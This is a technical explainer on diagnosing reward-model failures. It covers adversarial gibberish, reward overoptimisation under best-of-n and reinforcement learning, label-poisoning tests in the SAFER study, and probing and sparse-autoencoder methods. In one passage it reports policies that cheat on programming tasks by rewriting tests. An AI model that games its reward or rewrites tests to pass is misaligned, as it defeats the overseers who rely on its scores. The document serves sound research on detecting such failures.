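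Among ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those based on Gemma did, and ranked words about relationships lower. Before any preference training, the underlying language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to these words.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between them narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Experiments with smaller and larger datasets suggested that removing most of the difference takes roughly 100,000 comparisons. Even with that many, reward models based on Qwen kept a stronger preference for relationship words than those based on Llama or Gemma.

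Reward models fine-tuned from the same base model could all share a preference that didn't come from the labels. A person could easily describe this preference and might wrongly blame the labellers for it. Retraining from a different base model would be a better check than retraining with another fine-tuning seed.

The study doesn't isolate which feature of the base model is responsible, because Llama and Gemma differ in architecture and vocabulary as well as in pretraining text. It also used a fixed random seed, so we cannot compare the effect of the base model with ordinary variation between seeds. One-word answers differ greatly from the outputs of an optimised policy, although earlier tests with answers of several words had shown similar patterns.

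### Why a shared error need not be semantic

An error that appears in every retrained copy of the reward model is not always a wrong concept learned from the data, and an error that appears in only one copy is not always a stray high score.

Zhang and colleagues found high-scoring gibberish for reward models based on both Llama and Qwen, which suggests a structural weakness common to both families. But they ran a separate search against each reward model, and the successful gibberish was different each time. A particular string could therefore have a surviving share near zero even though every copy is open to the same attack. Repeating the search on each copy would reveal this shared weakness, which rescoring one copy's exploits would miss.

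Individual adversarial inputs can also transfer from one network to another. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), text optimised against one judge model also received the highest scores from three other judges. That text was hard to distinguish from ordinary responses, so the transfer may only reflect similar preferences among the judges. Researchers disagree about whether stranger inputs transfer because the networks share a defect or because they have all learned what *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes as features that are predictive but not robust.

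When the training data fit several rules, a wrong concept can also appear in only one copy of a model. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tuned image models to recognise whether objects were the same. Copies of each model began with identical weights and differed only in the order of the training data. In two of the set-ups, most of the five copies did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did much worse on all of them. The results of ordinary preference learning split similarly between seeds in the grid-world task with rippling water.

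Researchers can look for a wrong concept by taking the copy that makes the error and testing it on new outputs with the same property. If the exploit is a confident wrong answer, they could write other confident wrong answers on different subjects. A high excess reward for most of them would suggest that the copy has learned a rule about confidence, whether or not the other copies have. A stray high score should be more sensitive to small changes in the output than a score that comes from a learned rule. In one of the attacks on the Llama reward model, removing the last eighth of the gibberish lowered its average score from far above that of a good answer to well below it.

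## Changing the optimiser while keeping the reward fixed

Researchers can also keep the reward model fixed and change the method that searches for high scores. If two very different methods produce the same kind of bad output, the reward model is probably the cause. If only one does, the cause may be that method, or the other method may never have generated such an output for the reward model to score.

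### Ruling out a weak optimiser

An optimiser sometimes fails to find the behaviour that its reward favours. This failure can look just like the effect of a bad reward, so researchers should check for it before they compare optimisers.

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) gives an example from a classroom tool for reinforcement learning. An agent starts in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid and tries to reach a goal in the opposite corner, eight steps away. It gains 10 points for reaching the goal and normally loses 10 points for entering either of two pits, each four steps from the start. Reaching the goal or a pit ends the attempt. The agent loses 0.1 points for every other step, and each step of delay reduces the value of later rewards by 5%.

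Suppose someone changes the pit's reward to P. Walking straight into a pit is then worth

0.95³ × P − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857P − 0.285,

while the best route to the goal is worth 6.38. The two are equal when P is about 7.77.

| Pit reward | Value of the pit | Value of the goal | Best policy | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Goal | Pit, in 10 of 10 runs |
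| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Pit | Pit, in 10 of 10 runs |

The agent behaves the same way in both cases. At +20 it correctly optimises a wrong reward, while at +5 it optimises badly because it keeps falling into a nearby pit before it can learn the goal's value. Jueng admits to having first mistaken the +5 case for reward hacking. The edited reward does contribute to the +5 failure, since the same learner reaches the goal when pits carry their usual penalty, but a better optimiser would have avoided that failure under the same edited reward.

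Nobody can calculate the best policy for a language model, so researchers rely on the weaker check described earlier, which uses the reward model to compare the policy's outputs with known good ones.

### What each method can reach

Best-of-n can only select from outputs that the original model produces. If an exploit has probability p, the chance that it appears among n outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An exploit that appears once in a million outputs has only about a 6% chance of appearing among 60,000.

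Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so each round of sampling starts from where the last one ended. Suppose a policy can exploit a reward model that scores answers slightly higher for each added heading. Answers with two headings become more common, and some of the new answers have three. After many rounds, the answers may be mostly headings. An exploit with no such intermediate steps is harder to find, because the policy has to produce all of it by chance before training can make it more likely.

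Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so best-of-n could in principle find anything that reinforcement learning finds. In practice, it might need an impossibly large n.

A direct adversarial search can change a text piece by piece and keep the changes that raise the score, without relying on a language model to produce an exploit. Researchers can find high-scoring gibberish this way. The search is therefore the best of the three methods for showing that an error exists, but it provides the weakest evidence that ordinary training would encounter that error.

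Some searches stay closer to normal text. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes one called REFORM, which uses the same approach as *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. It builds a response one token, or word fragment, at a time, choosing among likely next tokens proposed by a language model. The choice depends on the reward model's score for the text so far, with some weight on fluency. REFORM looks for bad responses with high scores by taking proposals from a model trained on reversed preferences and favouring tokens that score high. To find good responses with low scores, it favours low-scoring tokens from a model trained on the normal preferences.

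REFORM found good responses with low scores more effectively than two simpler methods, which made random changes to the text or asked a language model to vary particular attributes. It was about as effective as they were at finding bad responses with high scores. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning would miss the good responses with low scores, because both search for high scores. A reward model could therefore pass every test for exploits and still steer the policy away from good answers.

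Retraining on corrected examples based on 5% of the training pairs made the reward model more robust, on average, to padding, repetition and misspelling, though slightly less so to capitalised words. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Pathmanathan and Huang note that their search finds failures but not their causes.

### The order of scores and their size

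Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n outputs, so its choice depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing every score r with f(r), where f is a strictly increasing function such as r³, preserves that order, so best-of-n still picks the same output from any set of n.

Reinforcement learning raises the average score, which also depends on the size of each score. Suppose a policy can adopt one of two habits. The first earns 2 points on every prompt, while the second earns 3 points on half the prompts and nothing on the rest. The averages are 2 and 1.5, so training favours the first. If we cube the scores, the averages become 8 and 13.5, and training favours the second, although cubing doesn't change the order of the scores on any prompt.

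A KL penalty makes the dependence on size easy to calculate. Let w be the weight of the penalty, so that training maximises

average score − w × KL divergence.

Setting the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives the ideal policy:

new probability of y = original probability of y × e^(r(y)/w) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With w = 1, a lead of 3 points makes an output about 20 times likelier relative to its rival, and a lead of 6 points makes it about 400 times likelier. Actual training only approximates this policy.

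This can matter a lot in the string model, which gives a proxy reward of 10 to one output in 10,000. Suppose researchers compress all the model's scores above 4 into the range from 4 to 4.1, keeping their order. The table shows how often each method produces the string.

| Method | Original scores | Compressed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, n = 10,000 | 63% | 63% |
| Ideal reinforcement learning, w = 1 | 57% | 0.4% |

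Researchers could try the same thing with a real reward model by compressing its highest scores and repeating the training. If an exploit disappears, the policy was probably using it because its score was so large. The reward model would still rank the exploit too high, and best-of-n sampling with a large enough n would reveal this.

Very small differences between scores cause the opposite problem. A reward model could rank every output correctly but give them all scores within 0.01 of each other. Best-of-n would still pick the best sample, but ideal reinforcement learning with w = 1 would hardly change the policy. So if a policy trained with a KL penalty shows no exploits, the reward model isn't necessarily robust, because its scores may have been too flat to move the policy far.

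### How far best-of-n moves, and what noise alone would do

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from a short calculation. Replace each output's score with its percentile u, the share of the original model's outputs that score lower. All n outputs fall below u with probability uⁿ, so best-of-n makes an output at percentile u likelier by a factor of nuⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs:

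log n + (n − 1) × average of log u = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n over the selected outputs.

This result is exact only if no two outputs tie and no single output is common enough to be drawn repeatedly. Otherwise it is an upper bound, and Wahi credits this bound to Beirami and colleagues. If every output has the same score, for example, best-of-n picks at random and the true KL divergence is zero for any n. Wahi also gives an example with five possible outputs, where the highest-scoring one has an original probability of 0.5%. Even if best-of-n selects that output every time, the KL divergence is only log 200, or 5.3, whereas the formula gives 7.3 for n = 4,096.

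The table below gives the formula's result for three values of n. It also shows the rewards we would expect if the reward model's only fault were random noise. For these rewards, we assume that the gold reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the proxy reward is their sum.

| n | KL divergence | Average proxy reward | Average gold reward |
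|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4.55 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Because the variances are equal, the regressional formula given earlier implies that half of every gain is noise. The gap between the two rewards grows from 2.0 to 3.0, but the gold reward keeps rising. We should therefore expect a widening gap from any imperfect reward model, and it isn't evidence of a wrong goal or of stray high scores.

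A falling gold reward needs another cause, such as the string model's rare but huge errors or the tone model's reversal at high confidence.

### Where the gold reward peaks

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to the gold reward under reinforcement learning, given earlier, is R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, they fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd).

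The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 well. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

peak distance = α / (2β), peak gold reward = α² / (4β).

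A figure caption in the paper gives α / (2β) as the maximum gold reward, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so

peak distance = e^(α/β − 1), peak gold reward = β × e^(α/β − 1).

With invented constants of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its peak gold reward of 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 draws. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, reinforcement learning reaches its peak gold reward of 3.1 at a KL divergence of 106. Gold reward falls back to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

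Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimise. This does not show that reinforcement learning is safer at a given KL divergence, because some of its divergence can come from changes that have nothing to do with the reward. Best-of-n changes the probability of an output only according to its score. Suppose the original model began 1% of its answers with a certain greeting, and after training every answer begins with it. If nothing else changes and the greeting affects neither the proxy nor the gold reward, this adds log 100, or 4.6, to the KL divergence, which is about as much as best-of-256 uses.

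A serious exploit can also occur with a small KL divergence. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy that moves towards an overrated output has a KL divergence of just 0.013. Its gap between proxy and gold rewards is still larger than that of a policy that moves away from the output and has a KL divergence of 0.28.

Gao and colleagues matched the methods more closely by comparing them at equal *proxy* reward. Reinforcement learning started with a lower gold reward than best-of-n but later reached a higher peak. The gold reward eventually fell under both methods, so the decline was not specific to one optimiser. The best-of-n result also shows that the original model could already produce the overrated outputs, although some may have been extremely rare.

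Changing the KL penalty was less informative. At any given KL divergence, runs with different penalties had about the same gold reward, so a stronger penalty worked much like stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their training settings.

### Softer and more cautious selection

Researchers can also change how a method selects from the same outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). Every output is equally likely when λ is zero, and the method approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows.

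They also describe four ways the average gold reward can change as n grows. Which one occurs depends on whether the gold reward rises or falls with the proxy reward at each end of the ranking.

| Among the lowest proxy scores | Among the highest proxy scores | As n grows, the gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gold rises | Gold rises | Improves steadily |
| Gold rises | Gold falls | Improves, then declines |
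| Gold falls | Gold rises | Declines, then improves |
| Gold falls | Gold falls | Declines from the start |

Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve of average gold reward against n can change direction at most once. This is true if gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the half of outputs with the lowest proxy scores have a gold reward of 0, the next 40% have 1, the next 9.9% have −1, and the top 0.1% have 1. The average gold reward is then 0.30 at n = 1, 0.37 at n = 2, −0.89 at n = 50 and 0.99 at n = 5,000. A reward model with several faults could behave like this, so a decline at the largest n that is feasible to run may not continue at larger n.

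Under soft selection, as λ increases, the average gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the gold reward and the proxy score among the outputs currently being selected. (Khalaf and colleagues first convert the proxy scores to percentiles.) The average gold reward therefore stops rising when the two are uncorrelated among those outputs, even if they are still strongly correlated among ordinary outputs. Researchers who have a gold reward can measure this correlation at each stage to anticipate the decline.

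To test soft selection, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy reward equal the gold reward except at the top, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Choosing λ this way requires some gold scores. The improvement is also weak evidence about the kind of failure, because less aggressive selection would help with both the tone model and the string model.

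Khalaf and colleagues also tried drawing n from a Poisson distribution and adding 1. If the proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the resulting KL divergence is within 0.007 of that of the ideal reinforcement learning policy with the same average proxy reward. So selection and *ideal* reinforcement learning are almost the same once percentiles replace the scores. When the two methods give very different results in practice, the likely reasons are the size of the scores and the way the policy learns.

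Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose a different way to measure a reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues had used the average squared difference between proxy and gold scores and concluded that best-of-n was not optimal. Sriraman and Block object that rescaling all the scores changes this measure but not which output best-of-n picks. They instead count how often the two rewards rank a pair of ordinary outputs differently. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal under that measure when methods are judged by how often their outputs beat the original model's.

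Reward hacking can still occur when n, the number of draws, is too large, because two rewards can agree on nearly all ordinary pairs but differ on the very highest scores. Sriraman and Block therefore propose a regularised version that penalises selecting outputs that are too unlikely under the original model, and they prove that its performance does not decline as n grows.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalised unusual responses individually. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar responses, so they subtracted a multiple of its error from the proxy reward. They tested this on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and mixed reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the highest percentage of correct answers at any n and the percentage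 at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model: best | Reward model: 512 | With penalty: best | With penalty: 512 | Penalty alone: 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline without changing the reward model. This suggests that the wrong answers with the highest scores were unusual, which fits the structural explanation. A penalty based on the activations of a random network helped much less, reaching at most 74.9% at n = 512.

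The results on the other two benchmarks are harder to interpret. Choosing the most typical response without using the reward model worked better there than combining typicality with the reward score. The reward model may have ranked even ordinary answers badly on these tasks, which would be closer to a semantic failure. Yu and colleagues had also trained the small network only on GSM8K responses, so the penalty may have favoured answers that resembled worked solutions to mathematics problems.

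### Interpreting agreement and disagreement between optimisers

Even best-of-2, the smallest search, can be informative. Wahi's five-output example has two versions of the proxy reward. One overrates two rare outputs, and the other overrates the most common output, which the original model produces half the time. We can use the published probabilities and scores to calculate what best-of-2 does with each version.

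| Overrated outputs | Gold reward, n = 1 | Gold reward, n = 2 | Gold reward, large n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rare ones | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| The commonest one | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

An immediate decline in gold reward means that the reward model misranks ordinary outputs, which is a semantic failure by the definition used here. An early rise doesn't rule out a semantic failure, because the tone model's gold reward also rises at first.

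The comparison between optimisers also depends on how far each one is run. When the proxy overrates the rare outputs, Wahi's stand-in for reinforcement learning ends with a gold reward of 0.40, while best-of-n approaches 0.10. The calculation stopped the stand-in at a weaker level of optimisation, when its gold reward was already falling from a peak of 0.67, so the difference does not show that reinforcement learning resists the fault.

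If an exploit appears under reinforcement learning but not under best-of-n, it may just be rare in the original model's outputs. Suppose researchers draw 1,000 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts and find no example of it. They can be 95% confident that its average frequency is below about three in a million, but reinforcement learning could still reach it through intermediate steps. Researchers can check for this by calculating how likely the original model was to produce the exploit. Any particular long answer is improbable, so the calculation should cover the feature that makes the answer an exploit, such as an opening phrase.

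Another check is to add the policy's exploits to the best-of-n candidates. If best-of-n now selects them, the reward model ranks them highest and the original model had just failed to produce them. If it still selects other outputs, the policy probably learned the exploits because of the size of the scores or the way it was trained. For instance, it may have learned one habit that scores well on average, even though higher-scoring answers exist for each prompt.

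When both methods find the same exploit, a faulty optimiser is unlikely to be the cause. The exploit can still be structural, as the string model's odd string is, because both methods would find a stray high score as readily as a wrong goal if the original model produced outputs with that score often enough.

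## Probing for the goal inside the reward model

All the experiments so far rely only on a reward model's scores. Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the text to the score. When a reward model overrates a false answer, its activations may still distinguish that answer from a true one. If so, the fault probably lies in how the network turns the activations into a score.

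To find out, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a named property of the text from the activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe. If h is the list of activations at one layer of the network, a linear probe for factual accuracy calculates

P(accurate) = σ(u · h + c),

where u · h means multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding up the results. The weights u and the constant c come from training on labelled examples. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and answers further along that direction get a higher probability of being accurate.

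### How to run the experiment

Suppose researchers suspect that a reward model prefers confident answers to accurate ones. A full experiment would have six steps:

1. Write pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". Write a confident and a hesitant version of each, so that tone cannot predict the label.
2. Run the reward model on every answer and record the activations at several layers, usually at the last token.
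3. Train a probe at each layer on some topics, such as geography and medicine, and test it on others.
4. For comparison, train one probe on random labels and another on the activations of the base model.
5. Remove or add the probe's direction in the activations of ordinary answers, and measure how the reward changes.
6. Apply the probe and the same edits to confirmed exploits.

The set of pairs can be small. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) wrote 80 pairs of sentences for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator, and knowing that an evaluator will check the output. For each concept, they used the average difference in activations across 60 pairs as the direction and tested it on the other 20. Each direction classified all 20 of its test pairs correctly.

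They then applied the directions to policies that could cheat on programming problems by rewriting the tests. The shortcut direction gave a cheating attempt a higher value than an honest one about 97% of the time, compared with 51–57% for control directions such as formality. The other two directions tracked cheating much less closely, although they had done equally well on the ordinary pairs. These were policies, not reward models, but the result shows why the sixth step is necessary.

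### Checking the probe

A probe can be accurate because it has memorised its training examples. In a reward model with 8 billion parameters, each layer's activations at one token typically contain 4,096 numbers. Unless the examples line up in a special way, a linear probe with that many weights and a constant can fit any labels on up to 4,097 examples, so its accuracy on the training examples means very little.

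Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for probes that predict grammatical properties of words. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears, so the probe has to learn the labels by itself. They defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 35 points. If it scored 90% on the control, its selectivity would be 5 points, and its 95% accuracy on the real task would be weak evidence about the network. On a part-of-speech labelling task, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than larger ones with similar accuracy.

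Selectivity is only a rough guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the best solution to such a control task is a lookup table, which makes the task quite unlike a real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers probed a random model, so control accuracy depends on the network's activations as well as the probe.

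Random labels on whole answers, by contrast, contain no pattern that could carry over to new topics, so a control probe should score about 50% on those topics. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports control averages between 49.8% and 50.2% on a two-way task, with real probes above 99.9%. A much higher control score would suggest that the test set contained near-copies of the training answers.

This control does not show whether the probe learned accuracy or something that usually accompanies it, because random labels break both patterns. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how early truth probes failed on simple negations, which suggests that they had learned properties that accompanied truth only in their training data. The test set should therefore include negated statements, such as "The capital of Australia is not Sydney", and topics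 absent from the probe's training data.

### Removing or adding the direction

Even an accurate probe does not show that the score depends on the concept. To test this, researchers edit the activations. A typical reward model ends with a layer that calculates

r = w · h + b,

where h now stands for the final activations. Let v be the probe's direction, scaled to have length 1. Adding α times v to the activations changes the reward by exactly α(w · v). To remove the direction, researchers can replace an answer's position along it, v · h, with the average position m of ordinary answers. The reward then changes by

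−(v · h − m)(w · v).

For example, suppose m is 0 and w · v is 1.5, and that an accurate answer has position 2 and an inaccurate one has position −2. Removing the direction lowers the accurate answer's reward by 3 points and raises the inaccurate one's by 3, so the direction accounts for 6 points of the gap between them. If w · v were zero, removing the direction would change neither reward, although the probe would be just as accurate.

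These formulas hold only for the final activations. If researchers edit activations at an earlier layer, they have to run the rest of the network to find the new reward. They should also try edits of the same size in random directions, since any large change could disturb the score.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, shows that calculation alone is not enough, because a component's calculated contribution to the reward may not predict the effect of changing that component. The final activations are a sum of contributions from the network's components, so the final layer's formula also splits the reward into one part per component. Nadaf calculated these parts for two widely used reward models on about 695 pairs of responses each. He then swapped each component's activations between the preferred and the rejected response and measured the effect on the reward. The rank correlation between the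 calculated parts and the measured effects was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other, whereas accurate predictions would have given a value close to 1. Nadaf suggests that other components may compensate when one changes.

The choice of layer matters too. Nadaf applied the final scoring formula to the activations at every layer. In one model, the score gap between preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. In the other, it did so between 64% and 78% of the way through, depending on the kind of response. A probe halfway through a network might therefore find a concept that has little influence on the final score.

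### Three claims that need separate evidence

These experiments can support three different claims:

- **The concept can be decoded.** A probe predicts it correctly on new topics.
- **The concept affects the score.** Editing its direction changes the rewards of ordinary outputs.
- **The concept affects the score on exploits.** The same edit also changes the rewards of outputs that the reward model overrates.

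Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make similar distinctions for language models that refuse harmful requests. Refusal may be decodable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use them to decide whether to refuse. An edit that makes the model refuse under the conditions tested may not work on new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Exploits pose the same problem for edits to a reward model, because they often look quite unlike the outputs researchers used to develop the edit.

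Suppose an inaccurate answer has a high proxy reward. The table shows what researchers could infer from the probe and the edit, assuming both passed the earlier checks. These inferences are not established diagnoses.

| Probe's classification of the exploit | Effect of the accuracy direction on its reward | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | Large | The score counts accuracy, but something else outweighs it. |
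| Inaccurate | Little or none | The score does not use accuracy for this output. |
| Accurate | Large | The network represents the answer as accurate, and the score follows. |
| Accurate | Little or none | The probe may have failed, or the high score has another source. |

In the numerical example, an exploit might be at −2 along the accuracy direction and receive a reward of 10. Its inaccuracy lowers the reward by 3 points, so everything else about it must contribute 13. The network distinguishes the exploit from an accurate answer, so researchers should look for whatever produces the 13 points.

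If the probe classifies the exploit as accurate, the representation may have failed. It is also possible that only the probe failed, since its training pairs probably did not resemble the exploit. A second probe trained on different pairs would help distinguish these possibilities.

Neither result is enough to call the failure semantic or structural unless researchers also measure the effect on ordinary outputs. In the tone model, editing the accuracy direction should hardly change the score of any answer. In the string model, it should strongly affect the scores of ordinary answers, while the odd string raises the score in some other way. The test is also less useful for gibberish, which is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

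### Which parts of the input a learned reward depends on

A probe requires researchers to choose a concept in advance. Some earlier researchers instead looked for the parts of the input that most affect a learned reward, as Tien and colleagues did with their robots. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which show how strongly the output responds to small changes in each part of an image. They believed they were the first to apply interpretability methods for neural networks to reward functions.

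Michaud and colleagues trained one reward network on the exact rewards from a small grid, where an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal block and nothing otherwise. The network received images from before and after each move. The saliency maps showed that it relied almost entirely on the later image. The researchers guessed that it had learned to give 1 point whenever no goal block was visible, because the agent covers the block on reaching it.

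They tested this guess with images they made by hand. When they deleted the goal block, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. When they added a second block, the reward for reaching one of them was close to 0. With many blocks, the reward was negative. Like the feeding robot's rule, the network's rule fits every correct label but fails on situations outside the data.

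Yet the wrong rule did little harm when Michaud and colleagues trained policies in a version of the grid with two goals. The learned reward led to almost the same results as the true one. It was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so the agent still had a reason to reach a goal. The researchers said the rule would fail badly if touching some object removed every goal block. Finding a wrong rule inside a reward model therefore doesn't show whether optimisation will exploit it.

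In the video game Seaquest, the saliency maps highlighted the score display. The reward network could predict reward accurately by detecting when the display changed. Its output became much noisier when the display was removed, but a policy trained on that noisy reward still did roughly as well as one trained on the true reward. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) later extended the idea of hand-made inputs to whole sequences of behaviour.

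### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to break activations down into many separate features. Its encoder turns the activations h into a much longer list of feature values z, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the activations:

ĥ = Dz + a,

where each column of D is one feature's direction and a is a constant. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ while keeping few features active, either by penalising active features or by allowing only a fixed number of them.

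Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. A network may represent more concepts than a layer has numbers by letting the concepts' directions overlap. If only a few concepts are present in any one text, sparsity can help separate them. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, so the name is a hypothesis that they still have to test on other texts.

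### SAFER: safety features in a reward model

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for features related to safety. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from three-quarters of the way through each network. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once.

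To find relevant features, they compared each feature's total activation on the preferred responses, h⁺, with its total on the rejected ones, h⁻:

contrast = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features and keeps rare features from getting extreme values. If a feature has totals of 300 and 100, and C is 100, its contrast is 0.4. GPT-4o then rated how closely the features with the strongest contrasts related to safety. The researchers kept 32 that got the top rating, including one for refusing to help with illegal activities and one for insulting language. In a separate check on 500 random features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as people more than 80% of the time.

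Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to give each preference pair a safety score, which was high if the preferred response activated the safe features more, and the unsafe ones less, than the rejected response did. In the poisoning test, they reversed the labels of the pairs with the highest scores and trained new reward models. They compared this with reversing labels at random and with choosing pairs by the gap between the two responses' rewards. The table shows accuracy on a standard benchmark after they reversed 5% of the labels.

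| How they chose the pairs | Safety, 1B | Chat, 1B | Safety, 3B | Chat, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| By reward gap | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| By safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Reversing the labels of pairs chosen by safety features did the most damage to safety judgements and none to ordinary chat. Reversing just 0.5% of the labels, about 500 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1%. When Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini choose the pairs from their text instead, reversing 5% of the labels left that accuracy at 91.9%, so choosing by features found influential pairs that the simpler method missed.

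In the denoising test, deleting the 4% of pairs with the lowest safety scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger one. Deleting pairs at random gave 93.0% and 94.3%, so the benefit of choosing pairs by score was small. Deleting more than 4% did not improve accuracy further.

Both tests change the labels and train a new reward model. They show that the features can find training pairs that matter for safety, but not that the original model's scores depended on those features. The features may also partly track the language of refusal, whether or not a refusal is appropriate. In one published example, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story. The preferred response gives harmless writing advice and the rejected one refuses. The label is correct, but the pair gets a negative safety score (−1.39), which counts against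 it.

Shi and colleagues directly tested only one feature's effect on the score. They multiplied its activation by five in 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The rewards of the preferred responses rose by an average of 1.04 points in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. This is early evidence that the feature affects the score on ordinary outputs. The chat result is less informative than it looks, because multiplying a feature that is close to zero leaves it close to zero. They did not report the effect of multiplying other features by five.

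None of these tests used exploits. For a reward model like this, an exploit might be a response that refuses at length and then gives the dangerous instructions. Researchers could check whether the refusal feature is active on such a response, and whether removing the feature lowers the reward.

### Causal Reward Adjustment: testing exploited steps

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) did test outputs that a reward model had overrated. They studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer. A language model proposes next steps, and a search keeps the four partial solutions with the highest scores. An exploit is a wrong step with a high score. One such step, which required a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5, scored 0.973. They found exploits in 49.5% of the cases where the final answer was wrong.

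Their method has three stages:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on each layer of the reward model. The training data came from 18,000 solutions with more than 190,000 steps.
2. Separate the wrong steps with high scores from all other steps, and select the features whose average activation differs most clearly between the two groups.
3. Score each step several times with the selected features set to different values, then average the scores according to how common each value is.

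If the score depended linearly on a selected feature, the last stage would be equivalent to setting that feature to its average value on every step. The feature could then no longer make one step score higher than another.

Song and colleagues tested two reward models with three language models on two sets of problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. The adjustment improved accuracy in all 12 combinations, by 0.3 to 3.6 percentage points. Average accuracy rose from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K and from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH.

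They also measured how the adjustments changed the scores. Adjusting the selected features lowered the scores of exploited steps by about 0.04 on average and hardly changed the scores of other steps, while adjusting random features had almost no effect on either group. This supports the claim that the selected features affect the score on exploits, but a fall of 0.04 is small when these steps often score above 0.8. It can still change which solution wins if two candidates have nearly equal scores. In one published example, a wrong step's score fell from 0.813 to 0.618, much more than the average, and the search found the right answer.

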